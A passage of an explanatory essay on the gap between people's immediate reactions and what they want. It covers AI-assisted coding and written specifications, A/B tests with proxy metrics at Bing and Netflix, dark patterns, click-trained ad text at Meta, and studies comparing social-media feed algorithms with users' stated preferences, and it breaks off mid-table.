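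In a larger study, the same people gave the instructions and judged the results. Zeng, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Generation of Interactive Visualizations with Vibe Coding*, gave 78 computer science students a week to build an interactive chart or map by describing it to an AI tool. The students reported that first results often didn't fully match what they meant. Asked about difficulties, 43.6% mentioned misunderstandings and the effort of writing a good prompt, and 37.2% said a new prompt could fix one thing but upset something else.

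These students could often see the output was wrong but struggled to say what would make it right, especially for spacing, positions and sequences of interactions. Some added more description beforehand, and 32.1% supplied reference pictures. More than half still changed between 10% and 30% of the code by hand. Choosing between versions would not have helped them much if every version had the same fault.

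The generated output could also change what a student wanted. One student was mapping American election results by state and couldn't think of an alternative to the usual coloured map. A bar chart from the AI made the student think about the size of each party's vote instead of geography. After more exchanges, the student settled on a chart that joins each state's results in two years with a line, whose length shows how far the state has swung. The student could not have listed this chart as a requirement at the start. We don't know whether it served the original purpose better, because Zeng and colleagues didn't test the charts on readers.

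Another student's project, a map of crime in New York City, looked fine but was misleading. Users could choose a range of years. For 2006 to 2024, the darkest colour stood for a value of about 302,000. When the user narrowed the range to 2013 and 2014, the AI's code rescaled the colours so that the darkest stood for about 34,000. The map hardly changed, although the numbers behind it had fallen by almost nine tenths. Someone who only glanced at the two views would have had no reason to object. A written rule that colours must keep the same meaning would have exposed the fault.

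### The return of the specification

Faults like these have led some engineers back to written requirements. In *specification-driven development*, a team treats a structured, machine-readable specification as the authoritative account of the product. An AI system writes code from the specification, and automated checks compare the two. In the strictest form, people edit only the specification, and the AI regenerates the code.

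In *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, Alenezi (2026) argues that vibe coding is useful for exploring ideas but doesn't ensure that software that appears to work is correct. An AI model focused on the current request can damage the structure of the whole system, and people who trust what they see may accept insecure code. If nobody records why the code works as it does, it is harder to change later. A specification gives the team something to check each new version against.

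Advocates have less evidence for the method than for the problems it addresses. Alenezi cites a 73% reduction in security defects when teams wrote fixed security rules into the specification, and a 50% reduction in time to market. But only two of the article's 44 sources are case studies of companies, and Alenezi collected no new data. The two figures measure security and speed, not whether users got what they wanted. Alenezi accepts that simple projects may not justify the effort of writing and maintaining a specification.

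Older studies give some support to the idea that precise writing brings out cases a demonstration would miss. Kwan and Berry describe an experiment at British Aerospace in which two teams specified the same secure communications gateway. One team also used a formal language, which has mathematically exact rules. That team asked the customer about 60 questions, including about eight on exceptional conditions. The other team asked 40, including three on exceptional conditions. Because only one team used each method, the difference could reflect the people more than the language.

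In another project, engineers wrote a formal specification for a system that helps helicopters operate from ships. Proofs about the specification found 16% of all the faults in the project and took 2.5% of the effort. Testing individual pieces of code found about the same share but took 25% of the effort. Tests of the complete system later found another 21.5%. Most of those came from mistakes in the requirements that people discovered only by running the system, even though the specification had been written very carefully.

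Specification-driven development has the same limitation. If TRW had used it, an AI might have built the one-second system exactly as the contract described. In NASA's terms, the method strengthens verification, but a team still needs validation. If an AI also writes the specification, its mistaken rule about registering at every login could pass every automated check.

Boehm described a similar method in 1988, when it worked only for small products in a few areas. A program would turn a formal specification into code, people would use the result, and the team would revise the specification and generate the code again. AI makes this cycle practical for many more products. A team that follows it can respond to users' reactions and still keep a record of what each one changed. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (Kolthoff, 2026) covers both generation and checking,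 with tools that turn written requirements into prototype screens and an AI agent that operates an application to check it against its requirements.

### What people can judge from a demonstration

The two approaches fail on different kinds of requirement. The table sorts some of the clinic's requirements by whether a patient could notice a problem when trying the booking app for a few minutes.

| Requirement | Could the patient notice a problem? | Another way to check |
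|---|---|---|
| The text is large enough and the buttons are easy to find | Yes | Test with patients who have poor eyesight |
| Moving an appointment takes few steps | Yes, if the patient tries to move one | Time patients on realistic tasks |
| The app stays fast on a busy Monday | No | Simulate a full day's bookings |
| No patient can open another's records | No | Security review and attempted break-ins |
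| Two people can't book the same slot | Only if someone stages it | A written rule and an automated test |
| Another developer can change the app next year | No | Ask one to make a change now |
| The receptionist doesn't get more work | No | Observe the reception desk |

Boehm advises specifying the parts of a system that are risky to leave open, such as the connection between hardware and safety-critical software, but not those that are risky to fix early, such as screen layout. The clinic could therefore write down its rules on privacy and double bookings before generating any apps, then use patients' reactions to choose among the apps that follow those rules.

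Maintenance is the hardest case to classify. A tangled program can look identical to a tidy one, and Boehm warned that products grown from early versions can become hard to change. Yet most students in the 1982 experiment said they would rather maintain the prototyping teams' programs, even though they considered the others better designed. Perhaps they preferred them because they were shorter, at 2,000 lines of code compared with 3,400.

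A demonstration can also mislead when the wrong people attend. Boehm describes a university project to build a viewer for newspapers and other large images in a digital library. The first prototype was fast and powerful, and the reviewers approved it. But it ran well only on Windows, and many of the library's users had Macintosh or Unix computers. The team eventually switched to a less powerful product that worked for everyone. Boehm thinks one representative of the Mac or Unix users could have prevented the wasted work. At the clinic, someone who books by telephone because they have no smartphone would be just as easy to overlook.

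For some goals, neither prototypes nor written requirements are enough. *Scientific American* commissioned a computer system to reduce the costs, errors and delays in processing its subscriptions. The contractor automated the part of the work that suited a computer, but most of the trouble came from the clerical work around it. The new system met none of the magazine's goals and produced more errors and longer delays than the old one. Boehm believes the result would have been the same if the contractor had developed the software in cycles, because nobody had worked out how it would reduce the errors and delays. Likewise, the clinic's manager could write a flawless specification for two-tap booking without learning any more about missed appointments than from the waiting-room vote.

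## A/B tests: short-run responses and long-run outcomes

The clinic could run an A/B test between the two-tap app and the one that asks for confirmation to learn which reduces missed appointments. This would avoid two faults of the waiting-room vote, since patients would be using the app because they needed to see a doctor, and each would have only one version instead of comparing several. The manager would still have to decide which outcome to measure.

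### From reactions to a launch decision

Suppose 1,000 patients use each app for six months. Those with the two-tap app book 1,200 appointments and miss 180, while those with the confirmation app book 1,000 and miss 100. A supplier who earns a fee per booking would choose the two-tap app. A manager who looks at the share of appointments missed would prefer the confirmation app, at 10% against 15%. A manager who counts the appointments that patients kept would prefer the two-tap app, at 1,020 against 900. The choice of app depends on the metric, even though the patients' behavior is the same in all three cases.

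Large companies automate this procedure. Software assigns each user to a version, shows them that version on every visit and logs what they do. If the evaluation metric differs between versions by more than chance would easily explain, the team usually launches the version that scored better. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test of six designs for a "Find a home" box on a Microsoft property site. Microsoft earned a referral fee when visitors clicked through to its partners, so the team used revenue per user as its metric, and the winning design raised it by almost 10%. The metric did not measure whether more visitors found a home.

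A strong argument for testing is that teams are bad at predicting what will work. Only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. In *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on A/B testing, Kohavi, Tang and Xu report success rates of 10–20% for some measures at Google and Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They also describe how a Bing employee's 2012 suggestion to lengthen advertisement headlines sat in a queue for more than six months. When a developer finally tried it, revenue rose by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States, without significant harm to the measures of user experience.

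Revenue is a poor metric by itself because a team could raise it by covering the page with advertisements. Many teams therefore add *guardrail metrics*, which a new version must not make worse. In an example from Bing (2013), extra links inside advertisements raised revenue but worsened the user metrics, probably because the links took up too much of the page. The team then made room by showing fewer advertisements per search. The combined change still earned tens of millions of dollars a year and no longer worsened the user metrics.

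### Bing's ranking bug

A bug in one experiment made Bing's search results very poor. During the test, queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had made its share of all searches and its revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, so by those standards the bug was a large success.

As Kohavi and colleagues explain, people who didn't find what they wanted had to search again, and the advertisements looked more useful next to bad results. To find a better metric, they split the number of queries into three parts:

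queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't serve as a metric, because the experimenter decides how many people get each version. Queries per session is ambiguous, since it may rise because people are struggling or fall because they have given up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people come back more often. Bing made it a key part of its evaluation metric.

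For example, a person who has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each makes 20 queries. If worse results push queries per session up to 2.2, the total rises to 22. If the person then loses patience and comes back only 8 times a month, the total falls to 17.6. A short test could easily end before that drop and show only the increase.

The new metric, sessions per user, has drawbacks. Running a test longer makes most metrics more precise, but it hardly helps with this one because the differences between users grow as the test goes on. Bing has to include more people instead. Kohavi and colleagues would also rather count the tasks that people bring to the search engine, but tasks are hard to identify, so they use sessions as a substitute. Someone who gives up on a search and tries again an hour later adds a session without being any more satisfied.

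Even the count of reactions can be wrong. In another Bing experiment, extra code slowed the page slightly when people clicked on a result, and recorded clicks rose although people were not clicking more. Some browsers drop the message that reports a click when the user leaves the page, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive.

Amazon had a similar experience to Bing's, according to one of its former engineers, who gives no figures. Pop-up advertisements won A/B tests there because they brought in more revenue in the very short term. They stayed on the site for months, until staff could show that they were hurting customers' long-term happiness and Amazon's revenue. That evidence took much longer to collect than the original test results.

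### How often the long run disagrees

The Bing and Amazon examples may be famous because they are unusual. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports the conclusions of a day-long workshop on predicting long-run effects, attended by 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, although the companies care about results over quarters or years. The standard problem is to use a week of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a change will affect the number of daily users six months later.

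The experts largely agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of cases. Kohavi and colleagues had earlier found no Microsoft experiment in which novelty or unfamiliarity turned a statistically significant result into a significant one in the opposite direction. Sigerson and colleagues add that the published literature probably exaggerates the problem, because reversals make better stories.

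The Netflix figure is less impressive than it seems, though, because most ideas fail and two decisions not to launch count as agreement. If 10% of tests led to a launch at each date and the two decisions were independent, they would still agree 82% of the time. Two months is also a short period for measuring long-run outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that the tests companies keep running are not typical, because teams usually stop early when an effect is very large.

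Reversals are more common in three areas. Games can get more money from players and then lose them. Pricing tests can mislead when some customers book much further ahead than others, as Airbnb found, presumably because a short test captures an unrepresentative mix of early and late bookings. The third area, the quality or relevance of content, has the best-documented cases. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a workshop, includes several of them.

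| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking for a random group | After 1 month, most activity was higher, with about 0.4% more posts viewed | After 2 years, overall activity was lower |
| YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style | After 3 weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After 3 months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group |
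| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | After a year, time spent was higher than in the comparison group |
| Bing made its results worse on purpose | People put more effort into refining their searches | People came back less often |

At Facebook, the largest effects came from removing the measures that limited clickbait and pages built mainly to carry advertisements. None of the long-run results in the table has a published effect size. The two-year Facebook result comes from a journalist's book and the YouTube result from an executive's account in another book, so outsiders can't check how large or certain either was. But all four cases fit the same explanation, that a misleading headline gets a click but makes the reader slightly less likely to trust the site later.

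Clickbait, irrelevant notifications and bad search results are also the clearest examples of people's momentary reactions differing from what they want. Reversals are rare across all tests, but this is only partly reassuring because those tests include changes of colour and loading speed. A company that ran 10,000 tests a year and had Netflix's reversal rate would still make about 500 decisions that it would have made differently six weeks later. If it deliberately searched for versions that draw the most clicks, it would probably run into these cases more often than a company testing ordinary changes.

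Meta (2022) describes a related problem at Instagram, which had been sending people the notifications they were likely to click. Instagram switched to a model that estimated how much difference each notification would make, and sent far fewer with no decline in engagement. Many of the clicks under the old system had therefore added little to Instagram's own goal, perhaps because they came from people who would have opened the app anyway.

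### Novelty and slow effects

An effect can change size without changing sign. A *novelty effect* occurs when people try something because it is new and then lose interest. When Pinterest added badges to get people's attention, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. The opposite is a *primacy effect*, in which experienced users do worse with a new design until they get used to it. Most of the workshop's experts considered novelty effects common but disagreed about how often these effects change a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of data.

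Many apparent trends of this kind are noise. Kohavi and colleagues show a graph from a test in which both groups had the same version, yet the effect seems to climb steadily over four days. A team might mistake such a trend for users learning to like a change. When a change does nothing, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that would contain 95% of results after three weeks. A team can check for a real novelty effect by looking only at new users, who have no old version to compare with.

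Effects on user retention tend to build slowly. On social media, according to Sigerson and colleagues, a change in ranking takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week test would measure about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%.

An effect that grows slowly can reverse a decision even if no individual effect changes direction. On Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the amount of advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. If extra advertisements immediately raised revenue per hour of listening by 3%, but reduced listening by 2% after two months and 4% after a year, total revenue would be up about 1% at two months and down about 1% at a year.

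Running every test for longer would not completely solve the problem. In *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues warn that long tests can be biased in several ways. If a site recognises people by cookies (small files in the browser), those who delete them may end up in the other group. The people who remain at the end of the test may also differ from those who left.

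### Surrogates

Since companies can't wait years to make every decision, they use a *surrogate*, a short-run measure that stands in for a long-run outcome. The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the outcome itself, such as using this week's activity to predict activity in six months. A *surrogate index* combines several measures into one prediction. The workshop's experts found the simple version hard to improve on, and they distrusted complicated formulas because nobody could explain to a manager why the result had changed.

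To build an index, analysts often look for early behaviour that correlates with later loyalty. Kohavi, Tang and Xu give an example of how this goes wrong. Users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. Heavy users run into more errors and also have more reason to stay, so adding errors would not reduce cancellations. On Pandora, estimates based on such correlations were often wrong about the long-term effects of advertising, and sometimes had the wrong sign. Sigerson and colleagues recommend learning surrogates from past experiments where possible, but few companies have run enough long experiments to do this.

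A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-run outcome once a team tries to raise it. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a company that finds people active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. A team could then send everyone a notification on day 7, which would raise activity that day, but that activity would no longer predict activity on day 60.

Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, shows how much influence a convenient metric can have. He studied 15 tests at Netflix, where he works, from a programme meant to increase what he calls "plays". Clicks come before plays and matter less to the programme, but they respond much more clearly. About 60% of the new versions had a statistically significant effect on clicks, compared with about 25% for plays. Chou calculated how much weight to give each metric to get the largest expected gain in plays. Clicks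 received 52% of the weight with the typical 5 million people in each group, all of it with fewer than about 2 million, and only about 10% with 25 million.

A company can reasonably base most of its decisions on clicks even when it wants something else. This worked for Netflix because clicks and plays moved closely together in its past tests. In Chou's simulations, relying on the substitute measure alone led to launching too many changes that did not improve the real goal. Larger tests made this worse unless the two measures matched perfectly, because a large test can show with high confidence that clicks rose even when plays did not.

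### Whose long run?

All these methods try to predict progress toward the platform's goals. Sigerson and colleagues say that platforms put long-term business outcomes first, and their standard example is the number of daily users. If a week's data correctly predict that number, the company knows how a change affects its own goal, but it could still be wrong about its users' goals, however long the test runs.

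Return visits are some evidence of what people want. People can switch to another search engine in a second if the results are bad, which is probably why sessions per user worked as a metric for Bing. The evidence is weaker when people have nowhere else to go. At the clinic, patients must use whatever app the manager chooses, so their continued use would be very weak evidence of what they want. The evidence is also weaker when people underestimate how hard they will find it to stop. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, such a person keeps coming back to a feed that leaves them worse off.

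A company could ask people about their satisfaction or well-being, but Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking seldom affect either enough for a typical experiment to detect. This could mean that the changes hardly matter to people, or that the questions are too imprecise and the tests too short to show an effect. Either way, a team that waits for satisfaction to change will end up deciding by the metrics that do change, which are mostly measures of use.

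### Designs that lead people to choose against their own values

To tell whether a winning design serves users, an experimenter needs to know what those users value before they see it. In *The transaction test*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues (2026) met this requirement in two experiments on *dark patterns*, designs that try to steer people's choices.

For the first, 7,430 people in six European countries said how much they valued a service protecting their personal data, from nothing to €5 or more. They then chose between two entertainment packages that differed only in price and data protection. The researchers set the prices separately for each person. Someone who valued protection at €4 could save only €1.50 by giving it up, so choosing the cheaper package contradicted their stated valuation. Participants knew they would earn more if their choice matched what they had said.

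The share of people who chose against their stated valuation was 38% with a plain design and 47% with a dark pattern. Hiding the data terms behind three dots that people had to click added 12 percentage points, an emotional sales message added 6, and the same message with a picture matched to the person's personality added 10. When people lost money for every second they took, the share was 45% with the plain design and 51% with dark patterns.

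The 38% is hard to interpret because some of these participants, like Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers, may not have had a firm valuation. But that can't explain why the designs made a difference, because the researchers assigned participants to designs at random. In the second experiment, they removed this uncertainty by giving 409 Italians a fixed value for each feature and paying them the value of their chosen package minus its price. Choosing the package without data protection always cost them money.

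| Design | Chose the worse package | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 36% | 4.1 points |
| Data terms hidden behind dots | 79% | 2.9 points |
| Colour and slogan promote the worse package | 53% | 3.5 points |
| Colour and slogan promote the better package | 21% | About the same as plain |

A company that wanted to sell customers' data could run an A/B test comparing the plain design with the one that hides the terms. It would see acceptance rise from 36% to 79% and might report that customers preferred the new page. The test would be sound, but the new page would leave customers worse off.

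Bogliacino and colleagues also conclude that regulators can't tell whether a design harms people from evidence that it changes behaviour, because the last two designs in the table use the same technique and differ only in which package they promote. A rule against every design that changes behaviour would ban the helpful one too. They propose asking whether a design leads more people to choose against their own valuations than a plain page does.

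The attempted remedies had mixed results. A confirmation screen showing people their choice made no significant difference, even when it also told them that the company had used their data to personalise the offer. Highlighting the better package reduced mistakes but did not significantly raise earnings. Using the plain page instead of hiding the terms also helped, cutting mistakes by more than half in the second experiment.

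These experiments show more about attention than about considered goals. A price someone gives in a ten-minute survey is a stated preference, and the values in the second experiment weren't the participants' own. The designer of the highlighted page also had to know which package was better for people. A real company may not know this and may have little reason to find out.

### Advertisements written for clicks

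In the tests so far, people designed the versions, but an AI system can also learn to write them from users' reactions. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used clicks to train the language model in Meta's tool for rewriting advertisers' text.

They started with past advertisements that had appeared in several versions that differed only in wording. For each pair, they labelled the version with the higher *click-through rate*, the share of views that led to a click, as the preferred one. They then trained the language model on these pairs much as in RLHF, except that the preferences came from Facebook users who didn't know they were providing them. They also penalized length, because the model otherwise wrote too much.

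Jiang and colleagues compared the new model with one trained to imitate good examples, in a ten-week test on 34,849 American advertisers in early 2024. Advertisers with the new model had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, about 3.3% of views instead of 3.1%. They also created 18.5% more variations of their text, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, but no more advertisements overall. Jiang and colleagues take the extra variations as a sign that advertisers liked the new model's suggestions better.

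Two groups reacted to the text. The advertiser was the model's user in the ordinary sense, and chose up to five of its suggestions to run. Readers saw only the versions the advertiser had chosen, and the model had been trained on readers' clicks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a later version could also consider how likely advertisers are to select a text. That would bring in more of the advertiser's judgement, but readers could still respond only by clicking or not.

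A click doesn't necessarily benefit the advertiser either. In a footnote, Jiang and colleagues call clicks a proxy for the true goal, purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Netflix likewise relied on clicks when plays were hard to measure. Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they report clicks, views and the amount of advertising created, not sales. If the new text drew in more people who were just curious, and the share of clickers who bought something fell by more than about 6%, advertisers would have sold less per view than before.

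The extra clicks could be good or bad for readers. Clearer wording might have helped some find a product they were glad to buy, while a more enticing promise might have wasted their time. Meta could investigate by asking people a week later whether they were glad they had clicked, or by counting how many left the advertiser's page within seconds. Meta's interest is easier to identify, because it sells the ads and benefits if advertisers believe they work.

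The model in this test was trained once, on old advertisements. Jiang and colleagues propose training it further on the results of its own texts, so that it could discover styles no advertiser has tried. It would then search for the wording that people click on most, with no one checking whether the clicks still led to purchases. The researchers also suggest using the method to generate online course material, guided by students' test scores and engagement. Those two measures could conflict, since a lesson that teaches something quickly may keep students on the site for less time.

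## Recommender systems: what people click and what they say they value

Jiang and colleagues proposed repeatedly training an ad-writing model on the results of its own ads. Social media companies have run a similar loop for years. Their *recommender systems* choose which posts or videos to show each person, record the response and use it to choose the next ones. These systems are the longest-running large case of optimizing revealed reactions. Twitter, now called X, introduced a feed algorithm in 2016, and such systems now select content for billions of people every day. Each post works like a small prototype, and people may react to dozens in one sitting.

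In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a post for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). The algorithm multiplied each probability by a weight and ranked posts by the total. A predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026).

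Suppose a ranking counts only likes and replies, with weights of 1 and 27. A user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.20 + 0.027 = 0.227. An insulting political post has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29. The user is ten times as likely to like the photo, but the political post ranks higher, partly because engineers chose to give a reply 27 times the weight of a like.

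Such systems were in use for years before outsiders checked whether people wanted the items the systems selected. In an earlier version of their paper, Milli and colleagues reported finding almost no studies that compared how well ranking algorithms and a simple baseline gave people what they wanted.

### Eight hundred Twitter users rate their feeds

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm had selected for each person and covered the page so the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then saw all the posts in random order. For each post, they said which emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like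 it on Twitter.

Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry posts however the platform ranks them, so the researchers compared the algorithm's feed with the chronological feed to account for people's own choices. The table gives the difference in standard deviations, which is positive where the algorithm's selection scored higher.

| | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
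| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's selection was also more partisan and more hostile to people on the other political side from the author (both by 0.24). It left readers with a worse opinion of the side opposed to theirs (by 0.17) and a slightly better opinion of their own (by 0.08).

Across all posts, ranking by reactions gave people only slightly more of what they said they wanted. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the typical post the algorithm chose would be more wanted than about 52% of chronological posts and angrier than about 68%. For political posts, people preferred the chronological ones. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site.

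These results fit a user whose impulses keep them reading things they would prefer not to see. They also fit someone who argues with political opponents on purpose but doesn't want to be shown more of them all the time. The algorithm's posts made readers feel happier (by 0.12), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected more happiness and less of the other three because they assumed that platforms need to leave people in a good mood to bring them back.

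The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than the Twitter users in a national survey. They also had to judge every post, including dull ones they could have scrolled past on Twitter.

### Ranking the same posts by what people said

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed for each person. Each post scored 1 if the person wanted to see posts like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The researchers kept the ten highest-scoring of each person's roughly twenty posts, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's selection, and more happiness.

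The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because the new feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. Ranking posts this way might make a platform's feed calmer but show users less from people they disagree with.

In an earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, by contrast, ranking by stated preferences reduced how much content people saw from their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, asking people to think before they answer won't remove it.

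The drawback may depend on how the feed breaks ties. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. But this adds a goal that the researchers chose, so the feed no longer reflects only what users said. The pool of posts was also small, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of it, which limits what we can conclude. Readers might have accepted polite posts from opponents if the pool had contained more of them.

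### Likes, reposts and replies

Milli and colleagues compared whole feeds, so their results don't show which reactions were misleading signals for the algorithm. Epstein and colleagues looked at the reactions separately. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American users of X to complete a questionnaire on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model then scored how strongly posts expressed each value.

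The table compares how people ranked the values with how strongly each value featured in different sets of posts. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other.

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| From accounts the person followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| The person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
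| The person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| The algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, and their likes and reposts also matched those values, but their replies did not. Only 6.8% of reactions were replies, but the algorithm's heavy weighting of replies could have given them a large influence. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, says in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that platforms treat both angry and approving engagement as a desire for more.

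The evidence for this loop is thin. The data on individual reactions cover 961 events from 149 people, so if 6.8% were replies, there were only about 65 replies across both parties. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs to be tested in an experiment. When they repeated the main study, the correlation for the algorithm's choices was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04), so the mismatch is much better established for Democrats.

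A person's values may also differ from what they want to read. Someone who values tradition most might open X for football scores.

X has changed the system since then. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds. X then gave predicted replies a fifteenfold boost when the post came from a friend, which Bier said had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data, but if he is right, X improved its feed by changing how it weighted people's reactions, without asking anyone what they valued.

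### Choosing news for somebody else

Kim and colleagues measured stated and revealed preferences in the same young Americans. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much they wanted such content in their ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them more than with unreliable ones. One participant described liking a single conspiracy post and then being shown many more.

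The study can't show how common such gaps are because Kim and colleagues selected only people who had one. Their criterion was also easy to meet. People qualified if they engaged with low-quality news but gave that category no more than one coin, and an even split would have given each post only 1.25 coins.

People asked to describe their ideal feed may give flattering answers, since few will admit to wanting gossip or conspiracy theories. Kim and colleagues tried to avoid this by having 20 participants choose from 15 posts and arrange them for an invented person, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative. Participants also explained their decisions. Their feeds resembled a popularity ranking even less than random orderings did, and participants considered them more satisfying.

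These feeds also had about as wide a political mix as the popularity ranking, whereas the feeds that Milli and colleagues built from people's answers left out political opponents. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that following stated preferences need not create echo chambers. But people may also want balance for others and agreement for themselves. People choosing for an invented person aren't tempted to flatter themselves as readers, but they may choose as a responsible newspaper editor would. With 20 participants, six of them political independents, the study can't show which explanation is right.

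### Sliders and interviews

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), users of X could control how posts were ranked by setting a slider for each of Schwartz's values from −1 (less) to 1 (more). A language model scored every post from 0 to 6 on each value, and the system multiplied these scores by the slider settings and added the results. If someone sets caring to 1 and power to −0.5, a post that scores 4 on caring and 2 on power gets 4 − 1 = 3 points.

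Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the new order had an average correlation of only 0.06 with X's order, so any two posts had about a 53% chance of appearing in the same order in both. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see.

The correlation alone can't support that conclusion, because shuffling the posts at random would also give a figure near zero. X's algorithm had already selected every post in the pool, so the posts it ranked least engaging were missing. Including them might have shown more agreement between the two rankings, or outright conflict.

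The experiments tested whether people could recognise the feed they had designed, not whether they liked it or would use it. Those who had changed one slider picked out their feed 73% of the time, and those who had changed several did so 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The slider settings correlated with people's answers to a values questionnaire at 0.39 on average. This correlation gives some support to the assumption that people want to read posts that express their own values, but it does not rule out that some X users want only something unrelated to their values, such as football scores.

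Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked people which feed they liked. Their 400 participants first described in their own words a feed they wanted. Half then answered questions from an AI interviewer about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. The other half wrote a second description with written guidance on what to consider. The system built a feed from each description, using real posts from the social network Bluesky, and participants compared their two feeds side by side.

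| Second method | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview often brought out something that people had forgotten to say. One participant had asked for news about "my community", which the interviewer learned meant northeast Ohio. Another had asked for sports updates and disliked the first feed because it was mostly about soccer. The interviewer asked which leagues mattered, and the second feed covered American football, baseball, basketball and mixed martial arts. Written guidance had no clear benefit. Many people barely changed their descriptions and couldn't tell the two feeds apart.

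The AI interviewer also turned people's answers into a long specification with examples of excellent, acceptable and unwanted posts, while people in the other group had to write everything themselves. Some of the improvement may have come from the detail the AI added, rather than from helping people think. A fairer test would have the AI expand both groups' descriptions to the same length.

The interview also seems to have changed people's standards. People who were interviewed rated even the posts from their first feed lower than the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues think having to say exactly what they wanted made people more demanding. The interview could have uncovered preferences people already had, or helped create the ones it then satisfied.

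Preferring one feed to another in a comparison is also a revealed reaction. Participants looked at twenty posts from each feed in a single session, much as the clinic's patients flicked through booking apps. Some who preferred their first feed called the interview version extremely repetitive. The repetition would probably be more annoying after a week, when a feed that perfectly matched someone's request might have become dull.

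### Endorsing a feed and using it

People may approve of a feed and still not open it. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) studied a small version of this problem with news articles. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read various articles, and trained models to predict both answers. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to 42 articles. Most received a recommendation based on one of these predictions, while a control group got a random article.

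The two models often recommended different articles. The model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, while the model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips. The table compares 2,504 people for whom the predictions differed. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
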